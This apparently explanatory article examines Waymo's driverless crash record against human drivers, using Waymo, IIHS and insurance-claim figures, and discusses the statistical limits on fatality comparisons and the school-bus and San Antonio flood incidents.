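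By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, summarises its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a third comparison, based on insurance claims.

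| Outcome | Source | Driverless miles | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | Waymo | 271.3 million | 95% fewer |
| Crashes in which an airbag opened | Waymo | 271.3 million | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with any injury | Waymo | 271.3 million | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with any injury | IIHS | about 50 million | 81% fewer |
| Crashes that people would normally report to the police | IIHS | about 50 million | 68% fewer |
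| Insurance claims for injury | *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* | 25.3 million | 92% fewer |
| Insurance claims for property damage | *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* | 25.3 million | 88% fewer |

The close agreement on injuries is reassuring, although both Waymo and IIHS had to rely on the mileage and crash reports that Waymo supplies. Newer cars don't fully explain Waymo's advantage, since it still had 90 per cent fewer injury claims and 86 per cent fewer property claims than people driving recent models.

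The results differ more between cities. IIHS found 76 per cent fewer crashes than for human drivers in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and, from a small sample, 4 per cent more in Austin. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover crashes of different severity. Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Crowded areas have more crashes, so this adjustment affects the result. Other operators don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

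We can learn little about the worst mistakes of Waymo's software from most of its minor crashes. Waymo reported 219 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2025, up from 69 the year before, and another 186 so far in 2026. The increase is partly due to a larger fleet. More than 80 per cent of this year's crashes caused no apparent injury, and in 82 of them the Waymo was standing still. Across all its cities, 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mile per hour.

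The full IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40 per cent less often. The second figure is some evidence that driverless cars don't simply provoke other people into hitting them, for example by braking unexpectedly. To make its comparison, IIHS had to sort 736 crash reports by how serious each crash was, and the researchers warn that this method won't be sustainable as fleets grow.

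### What the mileage leaves uncertain

Waymo pools its 271.3 million miles across many versions of its software because each version alone would have too few miles for a useful comparison. This is reasonable for measuring the overall effect of its cars, but a new version could be more dangerous than the pooled record suggests. The long-term trend gives some reassurance. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier study that found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, close to the current 82 per cent over 271.3 million.

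The figures also apply only to the conditions the cars have driven in. Waymo's comparison excludes motorways, where its cars have covered too few miles, and none of the cities it covers gets much snow. Waymo uses its own tests and a safety case, not this comparison, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that no unreasonable risk remains.

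Waymo's mileage is still too low to settle whether its cars cause fewer deaths. American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 300 million miles without a death to show a rate below one per 100 million, and Waymo's cars have already been in fatal crashes. The Los Angeles Times lists three, in San Francisco in January 2025, in Arizona later that year, and in Dallas in August 2026. Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of them. In Dallas, according to police statements in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), another car struck a man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

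If the two crashes in 2025 were the only fatal ones in the 271.3 million miles, the 95 per cent range for Waymo's rate is about 0.09 to 2.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The true rate could be anywhere from far below the human average to about twice as high. The comparison is rough because the national figure includes motorways and country roads. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. Waymo had about three serious-injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance, which makes a lower death rate likely. But a rare type of failure that kills several people at once might not have shown up yet.

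### When people and simulation miss the danger

A human backup can make mistakes too. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the assistant answered no and the car drove past. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car had correctly stopped and asked for help, so a test that counted only correct requests for help would have recorded a success.

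A person inside the car does not guarantee safety either. Cars from the start-up Avride had 16 crashes in Austin and Dallas within about five months, all with someone monitoring the system. According to Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*, federal investigators saw the cars merge into other vehicles, fail to slow down behind them and hit stationary objects. One crash allegedly caused a minor injury. A company should not remove the supervisor if its cars repeatedly fail in these ways under supervision.

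In February 2026, Waymo published examples from its new simulator, including a residential street under floodwater with furniture floating in it. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. The flood swept the car away (The Washington Times, 2026), but nobody was hurt.

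The car had noticed the danger but responded to it badly. The recall report doesn't cover what Waymo had simulated beforehand. Perhaps nobody had tried deep water on a fast road, or perhaps the simulated car got through when a real one wouldn't. Either way, billions of simulated miles had not prevented the failure. Counting hard stops probably wouldn't have given any warning either, because the car braked too little.

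On the day of the accident, Waymo responded with a written rule that barred its cars from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It applied the rule through weather controls and map changes. It then recalled the software in all 3,791 affected vehicles and began work on a permanent fix. The rule proved incomplete in May, when two Waymos stopped in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm. The company, which had believed it could repair the software while the cars kept running, suspended its service in six cities.
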